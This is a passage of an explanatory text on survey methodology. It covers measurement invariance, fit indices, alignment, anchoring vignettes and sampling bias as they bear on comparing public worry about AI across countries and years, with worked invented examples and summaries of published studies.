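Balanced statements can expose acquiescence, but a poor translation or a habit of avoiding strong answers may still distort a comparison. Researchers check for many such distortions at once by testing for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, regardless of country or year.

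### An answer as an equation

The test treats each answer as a simple sum. For item i in group g, where a group is a country or a year,

x = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Here x is the answer a person gives, such as 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The attitude, which statisticians call a factor, is how worried the person really is. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from what the person's answers to several items have in common.

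The loading is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when worry rises by one point. A statement with a loading near zero barely measures worry. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose worry is zero. It is higher for statements that are easier to agree with, so "AI carries some risks" has a higher intercept than "AI terrifies me". The error is everything else that affected the answer, such as misreading the question, and it averages out to zero over many people.

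Suppose the statement "AI makes me nervous" has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8. The expected answer is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 for someone whose worry is 5, and 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 for someone whose worry is 7. If the second person answers 8, the error is 1.4.

Average answers to an item can differ between two countries because people's attitudes differ or because the item's intercept or loading does. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart with only one item, so they cannot test invariance for Pew's question or for the World Values Survey's item on whether AI is good for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari reran their analysis of the World Values Survey item using only the background questions with enough answers in all 24 countries, and the results barely changed. They note that such checks do not establish that the questions work alike in different languages.

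### What has to be equal

When a survey measures concern with several questions, researchers fit the same model to all countries at once, a method called multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They first let most of the model's parameters differ between countries. They then require more of them to be equal, checking at each step how much worse the model fits the answers.

Configural invariance, the loosest level, requires the same items to reflect the same attitude in every country, but every loading and intercept may differ. It would fail if people who expect AI to destroy jobs also tended to be nervous about AI in one country, but the two were unrelated in another. If it holds, researchers can say that the attitude has the same structure in each country, but they can't yet compare any numbers between countries.

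Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so one more point of worry has the same effect on the answers everywhere. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether worry rises more steeply with age in Japan than in Brazil. They can also compare changes over time, provided each country's intercepts stay the same from one year to the next.

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. People with the same attitude now have the same expected answer in every country, so a difference between averages reflects a difference in attitude. Methodologists usually ask for this level before anyone compares averages, though some dispute that it is always necessary. (A further level, strict invariance, also requires errors of equal size. Comparing averages doesn't depend on it.)

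### How one item creates a false gap

In an invented example, two countries have the same average worry, 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and every loading is the same in both. The only difference is that the translator in country B used a verb for "harm" that also covers minor inconvenience, which makes the third statement easier to agree with.

| Statement | Loading | Intercept, A | Intercept, B | Average answer, A | Average answer, B |
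|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me nervous | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| I worry about where AI is heading | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AI will harm people in my country | 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Average of the three | | | | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Respondents in Country B look half a point more worried. If the three-item average has a standard deviation of 2 and each country has 1,000 respondents, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. A newspaper could therefore report a highly significant difference even though the two publics are equally worried.

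The test for scalar invariance checks whether a single difference in worry can explain the gaps on all three statements. If people in B were one point more worried, their answers would be higher by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to the loadings. The actual gaps are 0, 0 and 1.5. A model with equal intercepts fits these best with a difference in worry of about 0.7, which implies gaps of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. These are far from the actual gaps, so scalar invariance fails because of the third statement.

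But a scale on which every statement points in the same direction can pass the test and still give a misleading ranking. Suppose that acquiescence raises all three answers in country B by 0.7. A real one-point difference in worry would have almost exactly the same effect, so the model fits well despite the false gap between the countries. A balanced set of statements would distinguish acquiescence from a real difference in worry.

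### How much worse may the fit become?

Forcing a model's numbers to be equal across countries almost always makes it fit slightly worse, if only by chance. The traditional measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic, which sums up how far the model's predictions are from the observed averages and correlations. With thousands of respondents, even trivial differences between countries make it statistically significant, so most researchers rely on two other indices.

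The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a deliberately bad one that assumes the items are uncorrelated. For each model, researchers subtract the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model) from the chi-square. CFI is 1 minus the ratio of the real model's result to the bad model's. If the results are 200 and 10,000, CFI is 0.98. If requiring equal intercepts raises the 200 to 350, CFI falls to 0.965.

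The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom and adjusts it for the number of respondents, N:

RMSEA = square root of [(chi-square − degrees of freedom) / (degrees of freedom × N)]

A root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of zero indicates a perfect fit. Adding a constraint gives a model more degrees of freedom, so RMSEA can improve if the constraint barely increases the mismatch between the model and the data.

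The usual rule is that a level of invariance fails if CFI falls by more than 0.010 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. The methodologists Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed the limit for CFI in 2002, and Fang Fang Chen added the one for RMSEA in 2007. Both limits are conventions, like the 5% level in significance tests, and researchers adjust them. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) allowed RMSEA to rise by up to 0.03 when testing equal loadings, following advice for studies with many groups. The indices also don't measure how many points of a gap between groups are false. A scale can stay within the limits and still produce biased averages if several small differences in intercepts shift the averages in the same direction.

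### Four statements in Poland, Britain and the United States

The AIAS-4, a short scale of general attitudes to AI, has four statements that people rate from 1 to 10. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025), in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale*, compared the answers of 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans. The same one-attitude structure fitted all three countries almost perfectly. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI by only 0.003 but raised RMSEA from 0 to 0.031, so the researchers let the loading of one statement, that AI is positive for humanity, differ between countries (partial metric invariance). Requiring equal intercepts then lowered CFI by 0.025 and raised RMSEA by 0.06, far beyond both limits. Talik and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid comparing the three countries' averages.

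They attribute the problem mainly to the statement about humanity, because the other three concern people's own lives. The average answers suggest a different cause for the problem with the intercepts.

| Statement | Poland | UK | US | US minus Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 | 0.45 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 | 0.55 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 | 1.31 |
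| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 0.51 |

Americans were about half a point more favourable than Poles on three statements, but 1.3 points ahead on future use. Britons were less convinced than Poles that AI would improve their lives, yet more likely to expect to use it. No single difference in attitude can produce this pattern when the loadings are similar. Part of the reason may be that the British participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Such people may expect to use new software whatever they think of it.

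Talik and colleagues report 17 degrees of freedom for their model. With four items and three countries, a model with equal loadings and intercepts should have 15, or 13 if one loading stays free, so theirs must have contained extra constraints. If one of these was that average attitudes are equal in all three countries, a real difference in attitude would also have counted against invariance. The uneven gaps in the table suggest that scalar invariance would have failed even without that constraint, but perhaps by less.

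For anyone studying fear of AI, the content of the scale matters more than any of this. All four statements are about benefits or use, so someone who is indifferent to AI because she expects it to do nothing for her life or work can get the same low score as someone who dreads it. In a separate Polish sample of 510 people, Talik and colleagues compared the AIAS-4 with a longer scale, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). The AIAS-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the GAAIS's positive part and 0.48 with its negative part. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variance, which is about 69% for the positive part and 23% for the negative part.

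### A scale that passed in 12 countries

Oksanen and colleagues had more success with a scale measuring people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. In October and November 2024, 13,796 adults in 12 countries, from Finland to South Africa, rated five statements from 1 to 7. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered CFI by 0.001, and requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by another 0.009, just inside the limit.

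The researchers also gave the scale to several other Finnish samples and surveyed one group of Finnish workers twice, about six months apart. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested a different scale, asking 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. This table shows the result of requiring equal intercepts in each test.

| Scale | Groups | Fall in CFI | Change in RMSEA |
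|---|---|---|---|
| AIAS-4 (Talik and colleagues) | 3 countries | 0.025 | +0.060 |
| Military AI, as one attitude (Jungherr and colleagues) | 9 countries | 0.015 | +0.011 |
| Military AI, as two attitudes (Jungherr and colleagues) | 9 countries | 0.009 | +0.008 |
| Confidence in learning AI (Oksanen and colleagues) | 12 countries | 0.009 | +0.010 |
| Same scale | 5 Finnish samples | 0.006 | +0.014 |
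| Same scale | The same Finns, twice | 0.000 | −0.002 |

The last three rows fit the idea that trends within a country are safer than comparisons between countries. The scale worked most consistently when the same people answered it twice, with almost identical results, slightly less consistently across Finnish samples, and least consistently across 12 countries. But the repeat surveys were only half a year apart, and the result can't show whether questions about AI meant the same thing before and after ChatGPT's release.

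The rows on military AI show how much the conclusion depends on researchers' choices. If researchers treat support for lethal and non-lethal uses as one attitude, scalar invariance fails by CFI but holds by RMSEA. If they treat it as two attitudes, scalar invariance holds by both measures, although the two attitudes are nearly indistinguishable (their correlation is 0.96). Jungherr and colleagues call a CFI fall of 0.009 borderline and advise caution in comparing countries, while Oksanen and colleagues found the same fall and conclude that their scale works equivalently across countries.

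That conclusion is rather generous. The five statements all begin "I'm confident in my ability to", so habits of answering should affect them all in much the same way, which the test can't detect, as described above. Average scores ran from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil, on a scale from 5 to 35. Some of that gap could arise because Japanese people are reluctant to choose strong answers and Brazilians do so readily, and the test result would not change. The Brazilian sample was also better educated than the country's population. And five statements so close in meaning are easier to translate consistently than a set of items on job losses, fake videos and extinction, so a scale of concern may not do as well on the test.

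### Scales that include fear

The ATAI, a five-item scale, comes closer to measuring concern about AI risk, with statements such as "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". Its developers tested it on 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK, most of them students. The data fit a model with equal loadings across the three countries, but not one with equal intercepts. The Chinese sample had the lowest average fear score, but without equal intercepts this doesn't establish that it was the least afraid. The statement that AI will cause many job losses was only weakly related to fear, especially in China, where its loading was 0.23 (1 would be a perfect relationship). Respondents there could apparently expect AI to destroy jobs without being afraid of it.

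Jungherr and colleagues included four statements about the risks of AI in their nine-country survey. They report that answers to these statements were reasonably consistent within each country, with reliability, a measure of this consistency, between 0.71 and 0.82. This doesn't show that the statements work the same way everywhere, because people in one country could consistently score higher on all four than equally concerned people in another.

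The survey also seems to include a real case of unequal intercepts. Its questionnaire was originally in German, and the English version is worded more cautiously in two places. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Risk | German statement says that AI | English statement says that AI | Germany | UK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | will destroy many | is likely to displace many | 4.49 | 5.36 | 0.87 |
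| Threat to humanity's existence | will be one, if uncontrolled | could be one, if unchecked | 5.03 | 5.60 | 0.57 |
| Control over our lives | puts it at risk | puts it at risk | 5.05 | 5.34 | 0.29 |
| Manipulation of voters | will make it easier | will make it easier | 5.11 | 5.28 | 0.17 |

It is easier to agree that something could happen than that it will. The gap between Britain and Germany is large on the two statements that differ in this way and small on the two that match. The French version is as cautious as the English one, and the gaps between France and Germany follow the same pattern. They are 0.98 and 0.62 on the mismatched statements and 0.26 and 0.22 on the others. Germans may also be less worried about those two risks. But if the matching statements give the better estimate, Britons are about 0.2 points more worried than Germans, rather than the 0.5 obtained by averaging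 all four. A formal test of the four statements would have been worth running.

Other scales have national versions, but the studies behind them don't test those versions against each other. For the GAAIS, *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* used 1,406 people in the UK, and Cicero tested an Italian version on samples of 236 and 177. *GAAIS-J* (2025) tested a Japanese version on 3,689 people. The researchers removed the statement "Organizations use AI unethically", which had a loading of 0.17, and suggest that answers may reflect trust in institutions more than attitudes to AI. Removing it probably improved the scale for use in Japan, but the Japanese total now covers one item fewer than the original. The researchers did not compare groups, and they leave tests across languages to future work.

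The ATTARI-12 is the most promising of these scales for international use because it is balanced, with six favourable statements and six unfavourable ones, such as "I am afraid of AI". Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, tested it on 490 Americans and, in German, on 150 students. Among the Americans, about 21% of the variation shared by the items came from a separate tendency in how people answered the negatively worded ones. The researchers could not have detected this with a scale that lacked either kind of statement. However, they analysed the two language versions separately. Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page also lists Korean, Polish and Romanian versions by other teams, but gives no assurance of their quality.

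Tests within a single country are more common and usually easier to pass. Gnambs and colleagues (2025) found that a related nine-item scale worked the same way for German men and women and across ages, levels of education and employment status. But the same statement can work differently when only the use of AI changes. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports a comparison across several fields where people might find AI threatening. Equal loadings narrowly held (p = 0.052), but equal intercepts did not (p = 0.008) until the researchers let two of them differ. People with the same overall sense of threat found some statements easier to agree with in one field than in another.

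### Europeans and robots, 2012 to 2017

Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, compared both countries and years, though their study is about robots, not AI. They analysed three Eurobarometer surveys, from March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, each with a new random sample. Interviewers questioned 80,396 people in total, aged 15 or older, face to face, in the 27 countries that belonged to the European Union throughout the period.

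Respondents first heard a friendly description of a robot as a machine that can help on the factory floor, clean, or search for survivors after a disaster. They then said how positive their view of robots was, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether robots are necessary for jobs that are too hard or dangerous. Gnambs and Appel added up the answers into a score from 0 to 9. They found approximate invariance across countries and waves, meaning that the items worked similarly enough to allow comparisons, though not identically.

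The average score fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. The total fall was 0.21 standard deviations (d = 0.21). If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average European of 2017 would have ranked at about the 42nd percentile in 2012. The change was modest, about as large as the gap between men and women, and Europeans still viewed robots favourably on the whole.

Some of the later fall may be due to a change in wording, since the 2017 survey asked about robots and AI together. If the new wording made all three items slightly harder to agree with, the invariance test might not have detected the effect. The new wording can't explain the whole fall, because almost half of it had happened by 2014.

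The direction of change also depended on the robot's task. People rated how comfortable they would be with particular uses, again from 0 to 9. Comfort with a robot assisting them at work fell from 5.09 to 4.17 (d = 0.30), and nearly all of the drop came after 2014. Comfort with a robot performing surgery on them rose slightly, from 2.90 to 3.19, and comfort with driverless cars also rose slightly between 2014 and 2017. Each of these ratings comes from a single item, so the invariance result doesn't cover them.

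Attitudes also changed more in some countries than in others. The overall score fell by d = 0.41 in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, but barely changed in Italy or Portugal. The Swedes and Danes had been among the most enthusiastic, and remained well above the European average in 2017.

Only about 5% of the variation in scores was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. In 2017 the country averages had a standard deviation of 0.43 and individual scores had one of 1.96, so the between-country share of the variance was 0.43² / 1.96², or 0.048. Jungherr and colleagues also found a 5% share for military AI, in a set of countries that included China and the United States.

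Even with a share of 5%, particular countries can differ widely. Danes averaged 6.80 and Greeks 4.95, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Dane would be more favourable to robots than a randomly chosen Greek about three times out of four. For France and Greece, whose averages were less than half a point apart, the same calculation gives a probability only slightly above 50%.

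## What can be compared when that test fails or cannot be run?

Invariance tests usually fail when a study covers many countries, as Marsh (2016) notes in *What to do when scalar invariance fails*. Most headline figures about AI come from a single question, so they cannot be tested for invariance.

### One equation with two unknowns

Averaging over a whole country removes the error from the equation behind the test. If the loading is the same in countries A and B, subtracting one average from the other gives

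gap in answers = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in worry

Suppose people in two countries rate their nervousness about AI from 0 to 10, the average is 1.6 points higher in country A than in country B, and the loading is 0.8 in both. People in country A may be 2 points more worried, with the same intercept in both countries. Or the two publics may be equally worried, and a loose translation adds 1.6 points to the ratings in country A. Each explanation may also account for half the gap. Interviewing more people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from worry and how much from translation.

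Percentages have the same weakness, because the share of people who say they are nervous depends on both how worried people are and how worried they have to be before they say so. This applies to most of the numbers newspapers use to rank countries, including those from Ipsos, Pew and the World Values Survey.

Asking more questions about the same attitude does not by itself solve the problem, because each new item adds both an equation and an unknown, its own gap in intercepts. Three items, for example, give three equations and four unknowns. Researchers are always one equation short, so they have to add an assumption or evidence from outside the answers. The remedies below differ mainly in which assumption or evidence they use.

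### Three statistical repairs

The invented example of the translator who chose too broad a verb for "harm" shows how much the estimated gap in worry depends on the assumption. The two countries were equally worried, but average answers in country B were 1.5 points higher on the third statement and the same as country A's on the first two. The three statements had loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. A researcher who sees only the answers has to infer the gap in worry from them.

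The oldest remedy is partial invariance. Researchers start by holding the intercepts equal in all countries, find the item and country that worsen the fit most, free that intercept so it can differ, and repeat until the model fits acceptably. In this example, they would free the intercept of the third statement and estimate from the other two that the gap in worry is 0. They have to assume that the intercepts they still hold equal really are equal. Some researchers consider partial invariance enough for comparing countries, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. The drawback with more than two countries is that the comparison of Poland with Germany may rely on different statements from the comparison of Poland with Austria.

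With 30 countries and five items, there are 150 intercepts, which is a lot to check by hand. In 2014 the statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed an automatic procedure, the alignment method. It needs only configural invariance, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains. A program tries different national averages and calculates how far apart the intercepts would have to be for each. It takes roughly the square root of every difference, in loadings as well as intercepts, adds up the results and keeps the averages that give the smallest total. Square roots grow slowly, so one large difference adds less to the total than several medium ones.

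| Assumed gap in worry | Intercept gaps this requires | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | −0.6, −0.4, 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | −1.5, −1.1, 0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Alignment therefore picks a gap of 0. Adding up squares instead would favour 0.7, and the third repair, approximate Bayesian invariance, does something close to this. Researchers let every intercept differ, but state in advance that the differences follow a narrow bell curve around zero. This assumes many small errors that largely cancel out. If one item is badly off, as here, some of its error ends up in the estimated gap.

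Partial invariance and alignment give the correct gap in the example, 0, but only because two of the three statements are sound. If instead people in country B play down their feelings, so that their answers to the first two statements are too low and the third is accurate, the true gap is 1.9. Both methods still give 0, because the answers are the same as before. Someone would have to read the translation to find out which explanation is right.

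The tutorial *Alignment method for measurement invariance* (Rudnev, 2019) ends the procedure with a simulation, in which researchers generate artificial answers from their estimated model and see whether alignment recovers the averages they put in. This is a useful check on sample size and the number of unequal items, but it can't show that the estimated pattern of errors is the real one.

Published studies that apply these repairs to attitudes toward AI are hard to find. Talik and colleagues freed one loading in the AIAS-4, but when the test of equal intercepts failed, they reported no model with only some intercepts equal. They suggest dropping or rewriting the statement about humanity, and perhaps measuring personal and society-wide attitudes separately. It would have been worth trying to free the intercept for the statement about future use of AI, where the gap between Americans and Poles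 was unusually large. No prominent study seems to have applied alignment or the Bayesian approach to worry about AI, though one may well exist in a specialist journal.

A close parallel is *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which examines a 12-item scale of trust in scientists. The assumption of equal intercepts failed in every version of the model, and the attempt at partial invariance produced no usable solution. The researchers then ran alignment on several selections of countries and regions, including one with 37 and another with 24. Rankings of this kind can depend on which countries and regions are included.

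### Vignettes as a yardstick

Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed about twenty years ago, can help even when a survey has only one question about worry. In the best-known example, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes.

A pollster could describe two invented people in a survey on AI. Ana's bank uses AI to check her payments. She thinks about the AI when a payment fails, and then forgets about it. Ben has closed his account because the bank uses AI, and he sleeps badly whenever AI is in the news. Respondents would rate how nervous AI makes Ana, Ben and themselves, from 0 to 10.

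| Respondent | Ana | Ben | Herself | Position between Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina, country A | 2 | 5 | 4 | (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.67 |
| Rosa, country B | 5 | 9 | 6 | (6 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.25 |

Rosa rates herself higher than Mina does, but Rosa sees herself as only a little more nervous than Ana, while Mina places herself closer to Ben. Subtracting Ana's rating from each respondent's self-rating removes the intercept, and dividing the result by the distance between Ana's and Ben's ratings removes the loading. A more cautious analyst would use only the order in which each respondent ranks herself, Ana and Ben. Mina and Rosa would then tie, because both place themselves between Ana and Ben, and it would take a third vignette to separate them.

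The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that people use the scale for Ana and Ben in the same way as for themselves, which would fail if they admitted to less nervousness than they readily ascribe to others. The second is that Ana seems equally nervous to people in every country, which is doubtful where banks don't use AI or where half the public has never heard of it. Vignettes also can't correct a mistranslation. If "nervous" has become "irritated" in one language, people there will rate both Ana's irritation and their own. Vignettes also make interviews longer and add text to translate, which may be why the big AI surveys don't use them.

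### Comparisons that don't need equal intercepts

Researchers can answer some questions without knowing the intercepts. The main ones are about change over time, because a country's intercept cancels out of the change if it stays constant.

There is fairly good evidence that intercepts are steadier over time than across countries, though it comes from another subject. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) analysed six questions on trust in other people and in political institutions, which 546,954 people in 39 countries answered in the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2024. Between about 30% and 66% of the loadings and intercepts were unequal when Bratt aligned different countries in the same round. When he aligned different years within one country, the share exceeded 20% in only two of 31 countries.

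In one round of the same data, collected during the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, while countries that kept their interviewers had no such drop. Alignment did not detect the problem. Among 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, the share of unequal parameters for political trust was 27% before the switch, 18% during it and 23% afterwards, so the flawed round looked the most comparable of the three. This is probably because the switch lowered all the answers together, much as a real loss of trust would have. A survey tracking concern about AI could produce the same kind of false trend if it moved from telephone to online, and asking several questions would not expose it.

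Researchers can also compare relationships between variables within each country. Flanders and Nungsari gave each country its own intercept when they modelled how values relate to opinions of AI within groups of similar respondents. If a translation makes AI sound better to everyone in one country, that intercept absorbs the effect. In separate national models, they found that optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favourable view of AI in all 24 samples. This result doesn't depend on whether Kenyans and Swedes mean the same thing by "good for humanity", as long as any mistranslation affects optimists and pessimists equally. Jungherr and colleagues had a firmer basis for such comparisons, because requiring equal loadings in nine countries barely changed the fit of their military AI scale (a CFI change of 0.002 or less). But equal loadings across countries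 don't rule out that older people in one country, for example, read an item differently from younger people there.

Researchers can also ask each respondent about several dangers in the same format, rank the dangers within each country, and compare the rankings across countries. In this invented example, people in country C agree more readily with any statement.

| | AI | War | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
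| Country C, worried | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Country D, worried | 50% | 40% | 45% |

AI ranks last in country C and first in country D, although the published figure for AI is 20 points higher in C. Acquiescence does not change the ranking within a country if it adds the same amount to all three figures. But the ranking does not measure how worried people are. If war broke out next to country D, AI might drop to second place even if nobody there became less worried about it. Researchers can compare rankings across countries with the Munich Security Index.

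### Checking one question against another

Single questions from different surveys can be checked against each other by comparing the same countries on items that share as few weaknesses as possible. Two agree-or-disagree statements from one online panel may produce the same ranking only because acquiescence and the same unrepresentative sample bias both results. Agreement between Ipsos' statement and Pew's question, which offers a choice of three answers, is stronger evidence that the ranking is right.

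For example, a Korean preference for middle answers could explain part of the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea in Pew's survey. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in Ipsos' survey, which counts mild agreement the same as strong agreement and found 64% of Americans and 40% of South Koreans nervous about AI products. The two publics could be equally worried only if both surveys had large errors in the same direction, which is possible but not very likely. Readers learn less when the surveys disagree, because they measure related but different attitudes, and a country can rank high on one and low on the other without either survey being wrong.

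### Is invariance necessary at all?

Methodologists disagree about how much non-invariance matters. In 2021, Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in *Sociological Methods & Research* that the problem is overstated, and two groups of researchers replied. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restate the case in *Against the Mainstream*, arguing that a test can fail simply because countries have different averages on a scale with fixed ends. If half of a country agrees with a statement, the answers have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% agree, the variance is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With so little variation, the item can hardly correlate with anything, and its loading looks different even if people everywhere understand it in the same way. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that statistical models for ordered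 answer categories already account for this. That seems right mathematically, but it only helps if researchers use those models.

Researchers also disagree about what a scale is. In the usual model, one underlying attitude drives all the answers, so they have to be correlated. Welzel and colleagues see some scales as more like a tally. Bratt's example is a survey of drinking, which can add up beer and wine whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. A tally of AI concern could likewise add worries about job losses to worries about autonomous weapons, even in a country where different people have each worry. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way. For AI, the choice depends on the purpose. A government can use a tally to find out how many separate worries its citizens have, but it is a poor measure of a general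 fear of AI.

The sharpest dispute is over how to validate a scale. Welzel and colleagues would judge it by whether it relates to outside variables as theory predicts. A scale of AI worry would pass if more worried countries also wanted more regulation. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check already presupposes comparable scores. If 50% of people were truly worried and 60% truly wanted regulation in each of four countries, and acquiescence added 0, 5, 10 and 15 points to both figures, the published results would be 50 and 60, 55 and 65, 60 and 70, and 65 and 75. The two measures would correlate perfectly, entirely because of the bias. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* describes a simulation of the same effect. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, take a middle position. They agree that a narrow use of invariance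 tests can mislead, but they also found bias in the expected relationships, both in simulations and in World Values Survey data. The defenders of testing have the better argument here, unless the outside variable is something that survey response habits can't affect, such as how many people switch off an AI feature on their phones.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt counts among the critics, argue that a comparison can be meaningful without invariance, though they still consider the tests useful for checking data quality. An average over a fixed set of items remains well defined even if some items show a larger gap than others, just as a drug has an average effect even if it works better for some patients. They would remove an item only if there is a substantive reason to think it faulty, not on statistical grounds alone. They also favour treating the variation in the gap across items as an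 extra source of uncertainty.

For example, Britons scored an average of 0.48 points higher than Germans on the four risk statements that Jungherr and colleagues put to both groups. The standard deviation of the four gaps is 0.31, and dividing it by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 0.16. The resulting 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.8, before any sampling error, and a stricter calculation for so few items extends the interval to zero. Two of the statements are also worded more mildly in English, which is the kind of substantive reason that Robitzsch and Lüdtke require for leaving items out.

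### What each side would let a reader conclude

Bratt's results give the critics some support. Within a single round, simple country averages of the three questions on each kind of trust correlated at 0.98 or more with the scores from alignment, and averages of just one question correlated at about 0.96. Correlations over time within countries were usually as high, but for political trust they fell to 0.90 in Britain and 0.79 in Belgium. The simple averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow, which made differences between countries look clearer than they did with the aligned scores.

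A single AI question may not do as well. Alignment can miss an error that affects all items equally, as it did during the pandemic, so a question can agree with it and still be inaccurate. The correlation also depends on how much countries really differ. If errors are unrelated to the true national averages, a single item correlates with those averages at 0.97 when they vary four times as much as the errors, but at 0.71 when the two vary equally. National differences in attitudes to robots and military AI are small compared with the differences between people in the same country, so errors can more easily change the ranking of countries.

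A headline based only on Pew's question might read "Americans are more worried about AI than South Koreans". Meuleman and colleagues would let a reader say that more Americans chose "more concerned than excited", but not that they are more worried, since nobody can test the assumption this requires. Welzel and colleagues would accept the ranking if it fitted with other things known about the two countries. On Robitzsch and Lüdtke's view, the comparison is meaningful for this question, but another question might give a different gap, and one item can't show how different. All of them would let the reader report the answers, but none provides a margin of error for what a single question leaves out. The headline is reasonable because the gap is 34 points and a second survey in a different format points the same way. It would not be reasonable if the two countries were 5 points apart on one question.

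## Whose opinion do the samples represent?

Pew and Ipsos both find that Americans are more worried about AI than South Koreans are, but their agreement is good evidence only if both surveyed a representative sample in each country. Ipsos warns that in 15 other countries, of the 32 in its 2026 survey, its samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. These countries include Brazil, China, India and South Africa, and the results there reflect the more "connected" part of the public.

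### How people go missing

Coverage bias arises when a survey gives some people no chance of selection and those people think differently from the rest. An online survey can't select anyone who is offline. Ipsos also excludes people over 74 in every country except India. This age limit leaves out roughly one in five Japanese adults but only a few in a hundred South African adults.

Selection bias arises when a company's recruitment method favours some of the people it could have reached. Opt-in panels attract people who like surveys or need the money. For Google's 21-country survey, Ipsos also used river sampling, which recruits people from websites they happen to be visiting. Non-response bias arises when people who refuse an invitation or never see it have different views from those who answer.

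The same sampling flaw may bias two countries' results by different amounts. Poushter and colleagues report that 59% of Greeks aged 50 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States, the gap between these age groups was 7 points. If a tenth of each country's sample were under 35 but should have been 50 or over, the overall share more concerned than excited would be about 4 points too low in Greece and less than 1 point too low in the United States.

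### The offline majority

In 2021, 31% of people in Southern Asia and 29% in Eastern Africa had used the internet in the past 30 days, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. The World Risk Poll interviewed people by telephone and face to face, so researchers can use it to compare the views of AI held by people with and without internet access.

| | AI will mostly help | Mostly harm | No opinion or don't know |
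|---|---|---|---|
| With internet access | 44% | 26% | 27% |
| Without | 28% | 32% | 38% |

The error in an online survey is the share of people who are offline multiplied by the difference between online and offline opinion. Suppose 30% of people are online in country A and 95% in country B, and opinions in both follow the table.

| Share saying "mostly help" | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
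| Online survey | 44% | 44% |
| Whole population | 0.30 × 44 + 0.70 × 28 = 33% | 0.95 × 44 + 0.05 × 28 = 43% |

The online survey overstates optimism by 11 points in country A and by 1 point in country B, so it misses a real 10-point difference between them. The error for "mostly harm" is smaller, about 4 points in country A, because many people offline have no opinion. If the offline majority differed more from people online, the error would grow in proportion. For example, if 40% of people online and 70% of people offline were worried, the true figure for country A would be 61%, and the online survey would be 21 points too low.

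These calculations assume that the worldwide gap between the two groups also holds within each country, which may not be true. China alone could account for some of the worldwide gap, because its population is large, optimistic and well connected to the internet. Internet use has also grown since 2021.

Weighting can correct a sample that has too many graduates, but it can't fully make up for the absence of people who are offline. Among people with primary education or less, 34% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access. Giving more weight to poorly educated people in an online sample would therefore still overstate optimism. The same limit applies to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which reports that differences between emerging and advanced economies persist after controlling for age and education.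 Such controls adjust for differences among people who answered an online survey, but can't show what people who didn't answer it think.

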